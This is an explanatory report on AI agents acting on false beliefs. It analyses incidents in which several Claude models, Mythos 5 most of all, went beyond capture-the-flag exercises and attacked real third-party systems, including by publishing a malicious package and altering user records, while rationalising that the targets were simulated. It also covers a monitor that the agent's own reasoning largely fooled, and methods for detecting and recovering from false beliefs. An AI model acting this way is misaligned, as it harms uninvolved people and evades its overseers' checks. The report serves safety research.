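| Internal research model | They were part of a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into a third party's system | It recognised a real company and stopped attacking it |
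| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They belonged to the exercise | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget of text |

Mythos 5 reached the internet about 30 actions into a 1,881-action run. By about action 70, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, and wait for the fictional company to install it. At action 81, it wrote that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". It then wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

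Mythos 5 had poor reasons for thinking the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the sites' certificates, though the certificates were genuine, and it thought the date, 2026, showed that the environment was staged, though the year really was 2026. Gemini 3 similarly took the true date as a sign that it was being tested. Mythos 5 then took more than a thousand actions trying to get an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the package, all of them probably security companies' scanners, and Mythos 5 thought they were scripted actors.

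The internal research model, which was experimental and about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its assigned target until the test environment automatically shut that target down after 24 hours. While looking for the missing target, the model reached the internet and spent about 50,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word) on whether what it saw was real. Some evidence wrongly suggested a simulation, since one reply came back faster than the model thought possible over a real connection and a well-known public data store seemed to be missing. But a certificate matched the genuine one exactly, which suggested that the internet was real. The model decided that it was in a complete copy of the internet and that neighbouring machines were targets for other competitors.

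Opus 4.7 never thought its target was simulated. After failing to find the flag in the fictional company's systems, it discovered a real company with almost the same name and assumed the organisers had included it in the exercise. Anthropic later inserted questions at various points in a copy of the transcript. Opus 4.7 said the company was real in 89% of its answers and said it was authorised to access the system in 75%. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no authorisation.

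The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command to do so didn't work, and the model tried seven more times during the run. It never called the environment simulated in its recorded reasoning, but it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages and raised the possibility that they belonged to someone else in only 1%. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

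Only Mythos 5 and the research model treated the internet as a simulation. The other two mistakenly believed that the organisers had deliberately put these systems within reach. All four mistakes allowed the agent to continue.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones, because the briefing ruled out internet access and such exercises often contain realistic details. It still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

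By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in favour of what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

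The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the new runs. A small chance of stopping could still add up over a long run if the model decides fairly independently at each step, but the model might continue indefinitely if its decisions are closely linked. Anthropic doesn't know which is the case.

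### How far the briefing could justify the belief

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 exercises with this briefing. In 950, the agent is in an ordinary closed network, in 49 the internet is open by mistake, and in one the developer has built a convincing copy of the whole internet. An agent that knew these figures should start out about 95% sure that everything it can reach is simulated.

The agent then visits dozens of public websites and finds the expected content and valid certificates on all of them. If an ordinary closed network couldn't produce those results, only 50 of the exercises remain possible, and the internet is real in 49 of them, so the agent should now be 98% sure that it is on the real internet. The briefing doesn't favor either remaining possibility, because the developer would have written the same words in both cases. To stay 95% sure of a simulation, the agent would have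 to think complete copies of the internet were 19 times as common as configuration mistakes.

Training might have taught the models to expect simulations. Anthropic says that many of its training environments are simulated or otherwise cut off from the real world, and that this may bias models towards assuming a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly on a mock website or application and excused this on the grounds that the setting was simulated. In one case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The model was right that the card wasn't real, so this experience could have reinforced the assumption even if it weighed the evidence without bias.

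A mock ticket website is much easier to build than a working copy of the internet. A model that has seen thousands of mock websites has good reason to suspect that another site is fake, but much less reason to suspect that dozens of unrelated services are all fake when they behave correctly.

The agent also had to decide how much risk to accept. At action 81, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was continuing, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2%. A 5% chance of attacking uninvolved people should have made it stop and check. Across all cases where Mythos 5 admitted some risk of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

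### The same evidence without the history

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet by showing fresh instances of the model each tool return from the incident separately, without the earlier context. They judged 79% of the returns to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted a return that way only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. It described the returns as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and didn't address the question in the other 27%.

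The gap was smaller for the research model. Fresh instances judged 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation to be signs of a real system. The model had originally judged 31% to be signs of a real system, 38% to be signs of a simulation, and 24% to be ambiguous. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original result wasn't a rare accident.

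These comparisons show that the models could recognise much of the evidence, but the comparisons also exaggerate the models' bias. The fresh instances hadn't read the briefing, so they had less reason to expect a simulation. The researchers also asked them directly whether each return was real or simulated, while the original agent was busy with a task and often had no reason to raise the question. Even a sound reasoner may interpret a return differently when it knows what came before. Anthropic doesn't report testing a fresh instance with the briefing but no history, which would help separate the effect of the briefing from that of the task.

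The questions that Anthropic inserted into the Mythos 5 transcript partly address this problem, because the agent that answered them had read the briefing. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, the agent acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250, it did so in about 15%. The briefing hadn't changed, and the agent had spent most of the time between working with real email providers, which should have made it more suspicious that the systems were real. The drop is therefore better evidence that the agent evaluated its evidence badly than the gap between 79% and 1%.

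Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that nobody running the test would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The model may have held back its doubts from people, or the offer of privacy may have suggested to it that there was something to admit.

### Changing the evidence

If believing that the internet was simulated allowed an agent to attack, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely. Anthropic tested this by editing copies of the transcripts and letting the models continue from there.

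| Model and edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan: signs that the internet is real | Said it might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5: a line stating that the host is on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs |
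| Research model: real company's details changed to look fictional | Backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Research model: a statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | Backed off in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7: a record showing that the company is years old | Accessed the real site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before the edit |
| Opus 4.7: a notice on the site forbidding access | Accessed it in 23% of runs, mostly just to read |
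| Opus 4.7: a note from the operator forbidding access | Accessed it in 0% of runs |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit its stated beliefs. Evidence that it lacked permission changed the results, but more evidence that the company was real did not, because it already believed that. Its main failure was that it rarely questioned who owned the site or whether it was allowed to be there. It did so in only 1.5% of its reasoning in Anthropic's reruns of key moments.

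The research model's stated belief also seems to have affected its actions. In another test, Anthropic gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted this correctly and never attacked the real systems, but it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching like this could eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

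Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. When it saw signs that the internet was real, it expressed doubt but did not become more cautious. At an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it kept acting outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, whatever the evidence. In one run it noted that the package index looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". Only a direct statement that the host was real stopped the original plan.

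One explanation is that Mythos 5 acted unless it was certain that the target was real. It could then express serious doubt and continue, but stop when a tool return removed that doubt. It would have needed far more proof to stop than to continue, which is a failure of evaluation even if it sincerely believed that a simulation was more likely.

### Reminders and summaries

The agents' own recent actions also affected whether they stopped. Near harmful actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, Anthropic added a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of runs. When one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, it stopped in 55% of runs, and when three turns followed, it stopped in 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. The research model and Opus 4.7 showed the same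 pattern.

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A reminder is just as valid three turns later, so a sound agent should have obeyed it equally often in each case. But if the turns after the reminder came from the original run, the edited transcript would have shown an agent that had apparently read the reminder and ignored it. The model may then have continued that behaviour, much as models make more errors when their context contains their own past errors. If so, the experiment would overstate how quickly an agent stops following a real reminder.

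Summaries had less predictable effects. Anthropic's software summarised Mythos 5's context twice during the run. After the first summary, at about action 870, the share of answers that acknowledged possible real-world harm fell to nearly zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After the second, at about action 1,690, the share jumped to about 40% and then settled at around 30%. Neither shift followed a comparable change in the tools' output, so what the agent said about its situation depended partly on how its history had been summarised.

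### Signs of hidden doubt

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt that Mythos 5 didn't express in its writing. It used a tool that measures how closely the model's activations resemble those that usually come before a particular word. The tool detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences, although the model hadn't written any such words there.

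The other tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the text suggested that something was real. For example, the model wrote that it had reached a simulated payment page, while the tool described a real one. This description could mean the model recognised the real payment service, or only that it had reached the page it was trying to reach rather than an error message.

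The same tool also found consistent signs of rationalisation in 103 of the 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 wrote that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. It sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. The tool can also produce false descriptions. Anthropic considers these findings weak and inconclusive, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

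### A similar belief without the false briefing

Mythos 5 made the same kind of mistake in an incident at AISI, where it had not been given a false statement about internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model called the people it targeted "personas".

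Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined that run for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary Mythos 5 had written before a key part of the attack and replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. For each version, they either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the maintainer.

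After about four edits to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it continued the task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The edited summary still described the agent's earlier work on the attack and listed further steps, so the model had conflicting guidance, but it should have put the explicit ban first.

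Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, and listed the clearly invalid reasons it gave for saying no.

| Reason for thinking that the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Many human programmers use Claude |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI tools | 83% | Many real profiles do |
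| The exercise must have a solution | 34% | This assumes that the attack is the solution |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agree with one another | 1% | Agreement is evidence of a real internet |

All the invalid reasons found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Bad arguments for the correct answer, that the maintainer was real, might have been harder to spot. Less capable Claude models gave fewer invalid reasons, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave so many.

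As the attack went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. A separate model reviewed the tool output from 25 of these runs without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning. It found that the output was evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in six, and evidence for a link in only one. The agent's answers were therefore moving away from the evidence, as they had in the PyPI incident.

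These replications were simulations, so a model that suspected this would have been right. But Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of the runs that its tool returns might be fake, so this suspicion is unlikely to explain most of its behaviour. The original prompt also described a capture-the-flag competition, which gives some reason to expect staged people. Still, in the incident, Mythos 5 reached a similar conclusion without a false statement about internet access.

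### False belief, bias or indifference?

An honest false belief explains some of what happened. The research model and Opus 4.7 changed their behaviour when researchers changed the evidence bearing on their stated beliefs, which suggests that those beliefs influenced what they did. But both models had good reason to doubt their beliefs. The research model had tested the question at length and drawn the wrong conclusion from mostly sound evidence, while Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission without checking.

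Mythos 5 was closer to indifferent about whether the internet was real. It never tested this systematically, and in five places it wrote that its next step would work either way, though never while considering a harmful action. AISI's experiments also show that an agent can attack without first making a biased argument. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm. In the other runs, the agent may not have thought about harm.

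But complete indifference doesn't fit the whole record. An agent that didn't care whether its target was real would have continued after reading in a tool's output that it was. Mythos 5 instead gave up its original route every time, and sometimes looked for a simulated one. An indifferent agent would also have had no need to argue repeatedly that its targets were fake, unless it was writing those arguments for someone else to read.

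Biased reasoning best explains why Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm after it committed to its plan, and why its errors favoured continuing. Anthropic also found milder biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes across several models, mostly unrelated to simulations. In Mythos 5's training, the most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check whether it had broken a rule. This appeared in 42% of the flagged episodes, while "this isn't real" appeared in 0.5%. The rates didn't rise as training went on, and Anthropic found no single cause.

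The bias may have come from Mythos 5 treating its own repeated statements that the internet was simulated as established, rather than from a drive to finish the task. Text in an agent's reasoning can also make it more cautious: the research model stopped every time researchers inserted the opposite statement into its reasoning. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting a run with the agent correctly believing that the internet is real, then giving it evidence that it is simulated. If the agent held this true belief as firmly as Mythos 5 held the false one, its own earlier text would be the more likely cause. A drive to finish the task would be more likely if the agent quickly changed its mind whenever that let it continue.

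METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, which can be extended. AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR had not published its findings. It had published two other assessments concerning Anthropic, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

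## How can a false belief be detected?

Agents rarely warn anyone that a tool's output looks wrong, so operators need other ways to find false beliefs. They can check the input for a corrupted tool output or briefing, or check how the agent evaluates what it receives. Neither check can replace the other, because the input can be correct when the agent's evaluation is not, and a good forgery can mislead an agent that evaluates its input soundly. The factory agent's empty result, for example, would have passed any check on the input, because the database had responded correctly.

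### Checking the input

| Check | In the repair task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Question with a known answer | Ask the log tool for an entry the operator wrote a minute ago | Falsehoods that affect only other queries |
| Physical or logical limits | Reject a log entry dated tomorrow, or a disk that is 130% full | Empty results, and any stale or false value within the limits |
| Independent source | Connect to the database without using the log tool | Falsehoods in sources that share a fault or an attacker |
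| Provenance (where the data came from) | Confirm which machine wrote the log, when, and whether anyone has changed it | Mistakes by a genuine source, including a false briefing from the real operator |

Testing a tool with a question whose answer is already known works best when a fault affects everything the tool returns. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, asking the faulty Python program to print 1 would have exposed the fault. The same test would probably have failed with their search tool, because they rewrote only the text relevant to the agent's question. The test can catch a stale source only if the known answer changed recently.

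*ProbeID* (2026) detects when someone has replaced a trusted tool with a different one by comparing the tool's responses to test queries with a trusted record. It rejects the tool if the responses differ enough from the record, and abstains if the evidence is unclear. If the tool was already compromised when the record was made, ProbeID will accept its wrong behaviour. Because the test queries run the tool, they must be read-only or run in a sandbox to prevent damage.

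Limits catch impossible values, such as Kraishan's example of a fuel level that exceeds the size of the tank. But they would miss a faulty gauge that reads 60% too high on a 50-litre tank containing 20 litres, because the 32 litres it shows would fit in the tank. In the arithmetic experiment, a rule that a positive number raised to a power can't be negative would have caught about half of the false results for powers, because the other half kept the correct sign.

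Agents don't reliably apply such rules themselves. Kraishan told two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result matched what they expected, but this made no clear difference to how often they noticed a fault. If a limit is known in advance, ordinary software can enforce it before the value reaches the agent.

An independent source can catch errors that stay within the limits, but the agent has to find one. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns about evidence produced by the same workflow that benefits from the conclusion. For example, a coding agent may try to fix a security flaw and then write tests that pass. Those tests are evidence only about the behaviour they exercise, so the flaw may remain.

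Sometimes an agent can find little independent evidence to check a claim against. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied security agents that read falsified advice about software vulnerabilities. The agents rejected false claims about well-documented vulnerabilities but consistently accepted them about newer ones when the truth depended on how the software behaved while running. Consulting several sources helped when stronger evidence existed, but less when evidence was sparse.

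Repeating a query is a poor substitute for an independent source. *Don't Blindly Trust It* tested a filter that drew two results for each search and accepted them only if at least half of their distinct words appeared in both. The filter never accepted a corrupted result, but it also rejected many accurate ones.

| Corruption rate | Results the filter accepted | Chance that two independent results are both accurate |
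|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51% | 49% |
| 50% | 23% | 25% |
| 70% | 8% | 9% |

The last two columns are close because the filter worked by catching disagreement between an accurate result and a corrupted one, or between two corrupted ones. The filter would miss a tool that repeats the same falsehood, like the false calculator in the same study.

Provenance can show where a tool's output came from, but not whether it is true. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists authenticity, integrity and reliability as separate things for an agent to verify. A digital signature can show that the log came from the right machine and that nobody has altered it, but the machine may have recorded the wrong cause. The briefings in the Claude incidents would have passed a provenance check, because they came from the people running the tests.

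Agents may also make little use of information about sources. Yang and colleagues attached source labels to false search results and told six models to consider the labels. The models adopted 75.4% of the false answers without labels, 72.4% of those labelled as coming from Wikipedia, and 71.1% of those labelled as coming from X.

### How many alarms are right?

Even a detector that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false alarms if corrupted returns are rare. Suppose that 2% of returns are corrupted, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the sound ones. In 10,000 returns:

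corrupted returns flagged = 200 × 0.95 = 190

sound returns flagged = 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

share of alarms that are right = 190 ÷ (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

An agent that made 100 tool calls would get about seven alarms, of which two would be right. If it abandoned the task at every alarm, it would rarely finish anything. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only about 0.1% of unflagged returns are corrupted. In an experiment where half of the returns are corrupted, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time, which would overstate how reliable they are in ordinary use.

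Adding a second detector can make alarms more reliable. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 88% of the returns that both flag will be corrupted. But requiring both to flag a return misses almost 10% of corrupted returns, compared with 5% for one detector. The second detector adds little if both flag the same harmless oddities, such as an unusual date format.

An agent's own complaints would be a much worse warning sign. At the rates Kraishan measured, if 2% of tool returns contained plausible wrong values, only about 4% of the agents' complaints would be about a corrupted return.

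Asking an agent to be suspicious can have the same weakness. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) gave agents falsified data and then challenged their conclusions. The agents caught 96.7 to 100% of the poisoned cases when the challenge named the exact attack, but an operator can only name an attack they already know to look for. When the agents were asked only whether any of the data might be unreliable, their answers did not distinguish poisoned data from sound data.

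### Predicting failure from the first tool call

*Don't Blindly Trust It* also tested whether the first tool call could be used to predict that a run would fail. The prediction came from a simple statistical model based on how many words the question, the search query and the returned page had in common, how long the texts were, and how often the agent used hedging words. The model's inputs did not include the correct answer or which pages contained it.

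The study measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without the runs with shuffled paragraphs, which were the easiest to recognise, the AUC fell to 0.751 for Qwen and 0.763 for Llama.

For Qwen, the score dropped to 0.516 on runs in which the first page was misleading but later returns were accurate. The researchers attribute the drop to the later evidence, which can correct the effect of a misleading first page.

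The design of the test may also explain much of the drop. In the original runs, a tool that returned a misleading first page kept returning misleading pages, so an agent that started with bad evidence never got good evidence. In the new runs, every first page was misleading, so the first page could no longer be used to distinguish failures from successes. The predictor may therefore have been detecting a bad tool rather than a false belief.

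A failure predictor can also score high by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens in each run and assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90% to every attempt at the second. Its AUC across all 20 runs is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because every attempt gets the same score.

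Early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 when comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. Stopping runs early to save computing costs became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly found that measures of uncertainty predicted failure poorly in long research tasks until 80 to 90% of the run was over.

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. *Doomed from the Start* reports that a model's activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction, earlier than methods that rely on visible behaviour. Early prediction could save computation even if the activations mainly reflect how hard the task is, but it would not show that the agent had formed a false belief.

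Finding the decisive mistake afterwards is difficult too. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from different points in failed runs to see where their chance of success dropped. When they then asked four leading models to mark the first mistake, only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step.

### Do activations reveal a false return?

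Yang and colleagues' activation probes separated corrupted from correct results of the code-running tool almost perfectly.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.997 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.993 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.000 |

The experiment included only runs in which the agent went on to accept the number, so the probes weren't simply detecting whether the agent would reject it. Each probe was also tested on problems it had not seen in training.

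The probes may still have detected traces of how the researchers corrupted the numbers. Because half of the false results had the wrong sign, a probe could learn to flag negative results when all the numbers in the problem are positive. If the program also printed its inputs, scaling would make them differ from the numbers in the question. Scaling could also add decimal places to a result the program had rounded.

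The probes may instead have detected a mismatch between the tool's result and the answer the model expected. This would be more useful, because it would also apply to errors from other causes. But it still wouldn't detect falsehood itself, since a correct result would also produce a mismatch if the model had miscalculated. The Qwen models' reasoning often included references to a conflict, which suggests that the mismatch was at least part of what the activations recorded.

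Testing a probe on other kinds of answers would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could train the probe on scaled numbers, then test it on the correct answer to a slightly different problem, which is wrong for the original problem but was not scaled. They could also test it on correct answers to problems that the model gets wrong by itself. A probe that detects falsehood should flag the wrong answers but not the correct ones.

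Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show why such tests matter. The probes they studied for detecting harmful requests were over 98% accurate on familiar data but failed almost completely on some new sets of harmful requests. When the researchers replaced the harmful content with something harmless, such as changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions, the probes still labelled most of the requests as harmful. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data. Running a similar text-only classifier on the tool outputs would show how much of Yang and colleagues' result depends on the model's activations.

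Evidence is mixed on how well probes transfer to new kinds of tool error. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs to predict when an agent would make a wrong tool call, then tested the probes under several kinds of attack. In the worst case, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.431, which is worse than chance. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about each word of the call, scored 0.758. For the other models and conditions, the differences between the probes and the simpler measures were not statistically significant in the main test.

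By contrast, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that probes could detect kinds of tool-calling error that were not in their training data. Those probes read the model's middle layers, while Bhandari and Lingthep's read the last layer, which may partly explain the difference in results. Both studies looked for wrong calls by the agent, so neither shows that a probe can detect a false result from a tool.

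Even a reliable probe would show only that the model's activations encoded some information about the tool's output. The financial agent's activations also distinguished reversed ratings from accurate ones, but this did not make its advice safer.

### Checking the evaluation

The correctness of an answer doesn't show whether the agent reasoned well. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that an agent needs a signal of whether its reasoning was sound. No study has yet measured such a signal, and the available checks are indirect.

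One way to detect a false belief is to give the same evidence to a fresh instance of the model. Anthropic did this and found that fresh instances recognised signs of the real internet that the original agents had explained away. If the fresh instance reaches the same false conclusion, the tool's output may itself be misleading. If it reaches a different one, the original agent's history has probably affected how it reads the evidence. The fresh instance should see the briefing, so that it has the same reasons for its initial beliefs, but not the original agent's reasoning. An overseer who reads that reasoning can also be persuaded of the false belief.

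Agreement between two instances of the same model is weak confirmation, because they share the same training. If the model wrongly believes the year is 2024, for example, both instances may dismiss an accurate news article as fake.

An operator can also ask the agent in advance what evidence would change its conclusion. Before the repair agent investigates the database, it might say that a successful direct connection would rule out its diagnosis. If it then connects successfully and still blames the database, it is keeping a diagnosis that its own test ruled out.

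A question meant to detect a false belief has to include specific evidence. Anthropic asked its internal research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on with its task, usually arguing that its targets were simulated or narrowing what it would do. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because the model could sincerely intend to stop at a real target while believing that this one was fake. A stronger test would have been to ask which certificate or company record would show that the target was real.

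The agent can also give its expectations as numbers. With the figures from the earlier "connection refused" example, seeing that line should raise its belief that the database is down from 20% to about 69%. If it then says 95%, it has overreacted by its own figures, and if it still says 20%, it has ignored the evidence. This only tests whether the agent is consistent, since its initial figures may be wrong.

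Asking for this information afterwards is less reliable. Anthropic told the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive while explaining away signs of a real internet, and asked whether this was biased. The model at least partly agreed every time, and in 28% of its answers it also changed its conclusion and said the internet was real. But the question described the bias, so in some of these answers the model may have just been agreeing with the questioner.

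The remaining method is to compare what an agent says with what it does. Mythos 5, for example, expressed more doubt when it saw signs that its internet access was real, but did not become more cautious. Such a mismatch is easier to interpret if the agent had a simple way to act on its doubt. An agent that says there is a 5% chance of harming a real company, but declines a quick check that would settle the question, either doesn't believe its own estimate or doesn't give the harm enough weight.

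Anthropic tried something similar by giving the research model a command to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. The model always used the command within four turns of discovering that its original target was gone. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns in 40% of runs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was somewhat reluctant to attack systems that might be real. The model may also have used the command because it could no longer complete the task. It would help to separate these explanations if the same command were offered when the target was missing but every other system was clearly simulated.

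Actions can also reveal doubts that an agent doesn't state. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models mentioned fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often. A changed action is only weak evidence of doubt, however, because an agent may do so for many other reasons.

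## What helps an agent recover?

Detecting a false return doesn't undo what an agent has already concluded from it. By the time the repair agent notices that its log is a day old, it may have blamed the database, restarted it, and interpreted several other returns to fit that diagnosis. To recover, it has to work out which conclusions depended on the log, then look for better evidence. If it finds none, it needs another way to answer or permission to stop.

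### Recovery in the repair task

Suppose the log tool returned the line "connection to database refused", and the agent then wrote or did the following.

| What the agent wrote or did | What it rested on | Once the log proves to be old |
|---|---|---|
| The checkout service is failing | The briefing | Keep |
| The database is down | The log | Withdraw |
| One query took nine seconds | The monitoring tool | Keep |
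| The slow query is a symptom of the outage | The log and the monitoring tool | Withdraw |
| The certificate doesn't need checking | The diagnosis | Withdraw |
| Restarted the database | The diagnosis | Report it and check for damage |

The agent should first disregard the log and anything else it read from the same file, without concluding that the opposite is true. In the earlier calculation, the log line raised the probability that the database was down from 20% to 69%. An old log is equally likely to contain that line whether or not the database is down now, so the probability should return to 20% rather than fall to zero.

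The agent should then withdraw every conclusion that depended on the log. The slow query did happen, but the agent no longer has a reason to call it a symptom. The agent also has to reopen questions it closed, such as whether the certificate has expired. It can't undo the restart, which may have interrupted other services.

Next, the agent needs evidence that doesn't come from the log tool, so it tries connecting to the database directly. Suppose this succeeds 95% of the time when the database is up and 1% of the time when it is down. If the connection succeeds, the odds that the database is down fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 380, and the agent can move on to the certificate. If the agent had looked for new evidence before withdrawing its diagnosis, it might have taken a slightly slow connection as further proof of an outage.

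If the agent can't connect to the database or read the certificate, it can use its parametric knowledge to list common causes of checkout failures, but not to determine which one applies here. It should tell the operator that the cause is unknown, that it restarted the database because of an old log, and what access it would need to continue.

### Why withdrawal is hard in a running text

The computer scientist Jon Doyle described the classic method for withdrawing conclusions in his 1979 paper *A Truth Maintenance System*. Doyle's system works alongside a reasoning program and records why the program believes each thing. Every belief has one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. The system marks a belief "in" while at least one justification holds and "out" when none does. When it marks a belief "out", it re-examines everything that depended on that belief.

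In the repair task, marking the log "out" would remove the only justification for "the database is down", so that belief would go "out" too, along with the conclusions that depend on it. If the operator had separately reported that the database was unreachable, the belief would stay "in". The system also doesn't allow circular support, so an agent couldn't keep believing in the outage because of something it had only interpreted as a symptom because it believed in the outage.

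A justification can also depend on the absence of a belief. An agent might assume that the certificate is valid as long as nothing suggests otherwise, and drop that assumption as soon as something does. When the program reaches a contradiction, the system traces it back to the assumptions that led to it and withdraws one of them. But the system only manages the consequences of a change, so something else has to establish that the log is old.

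An agent built on a language model usually has no such record. In its context, "the database is down" is a sentence with no link to the log line behind it. The agent may repeat this conclusion in different words in a plan, a message to another agent and a saved file. To withdraw it, the model has to reread its context and work out which statements rest on the log line, which is impossible if a summary has dropped that line.

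Adding a correction leaves the old text in place, so the model reads both at every later step. Deleting the old text is also risky. When Pakhomov and colleagues edited an agent's history to hide a mistake that was still present in the environment, the agent that took over did worse. A truthful note about the mistake helped.

An agent's written conclusions can even persuade a separate model that reads them. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, in which the agent called everything a simulation, and about 50% when it saw only the messages, tool calls and tool results.

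These results suggest a compromise. An operator could give a fresh instance the briefing, the tool results that are still trustworthy and a complete list of the actions already taken, but leave out the earlier reasoning. The fresh instance would have to repeat some good work, but it wouldn't have to find and reject each bad conclusion.

### Which factor each remedy addresses

Researchers have mostly tested remedies for single steps of this procedure.

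| Remedy | What it changes | Factor it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that rejects suspect returns | What reaches the agent | First |
| Reliability label | What the agent knows about a return | Second, if the agent uses the label |
| Prompt to compare or verify | How the agent weighs a return and whether it looks for other evidence | Second, and also the first if the new evidence is sound |
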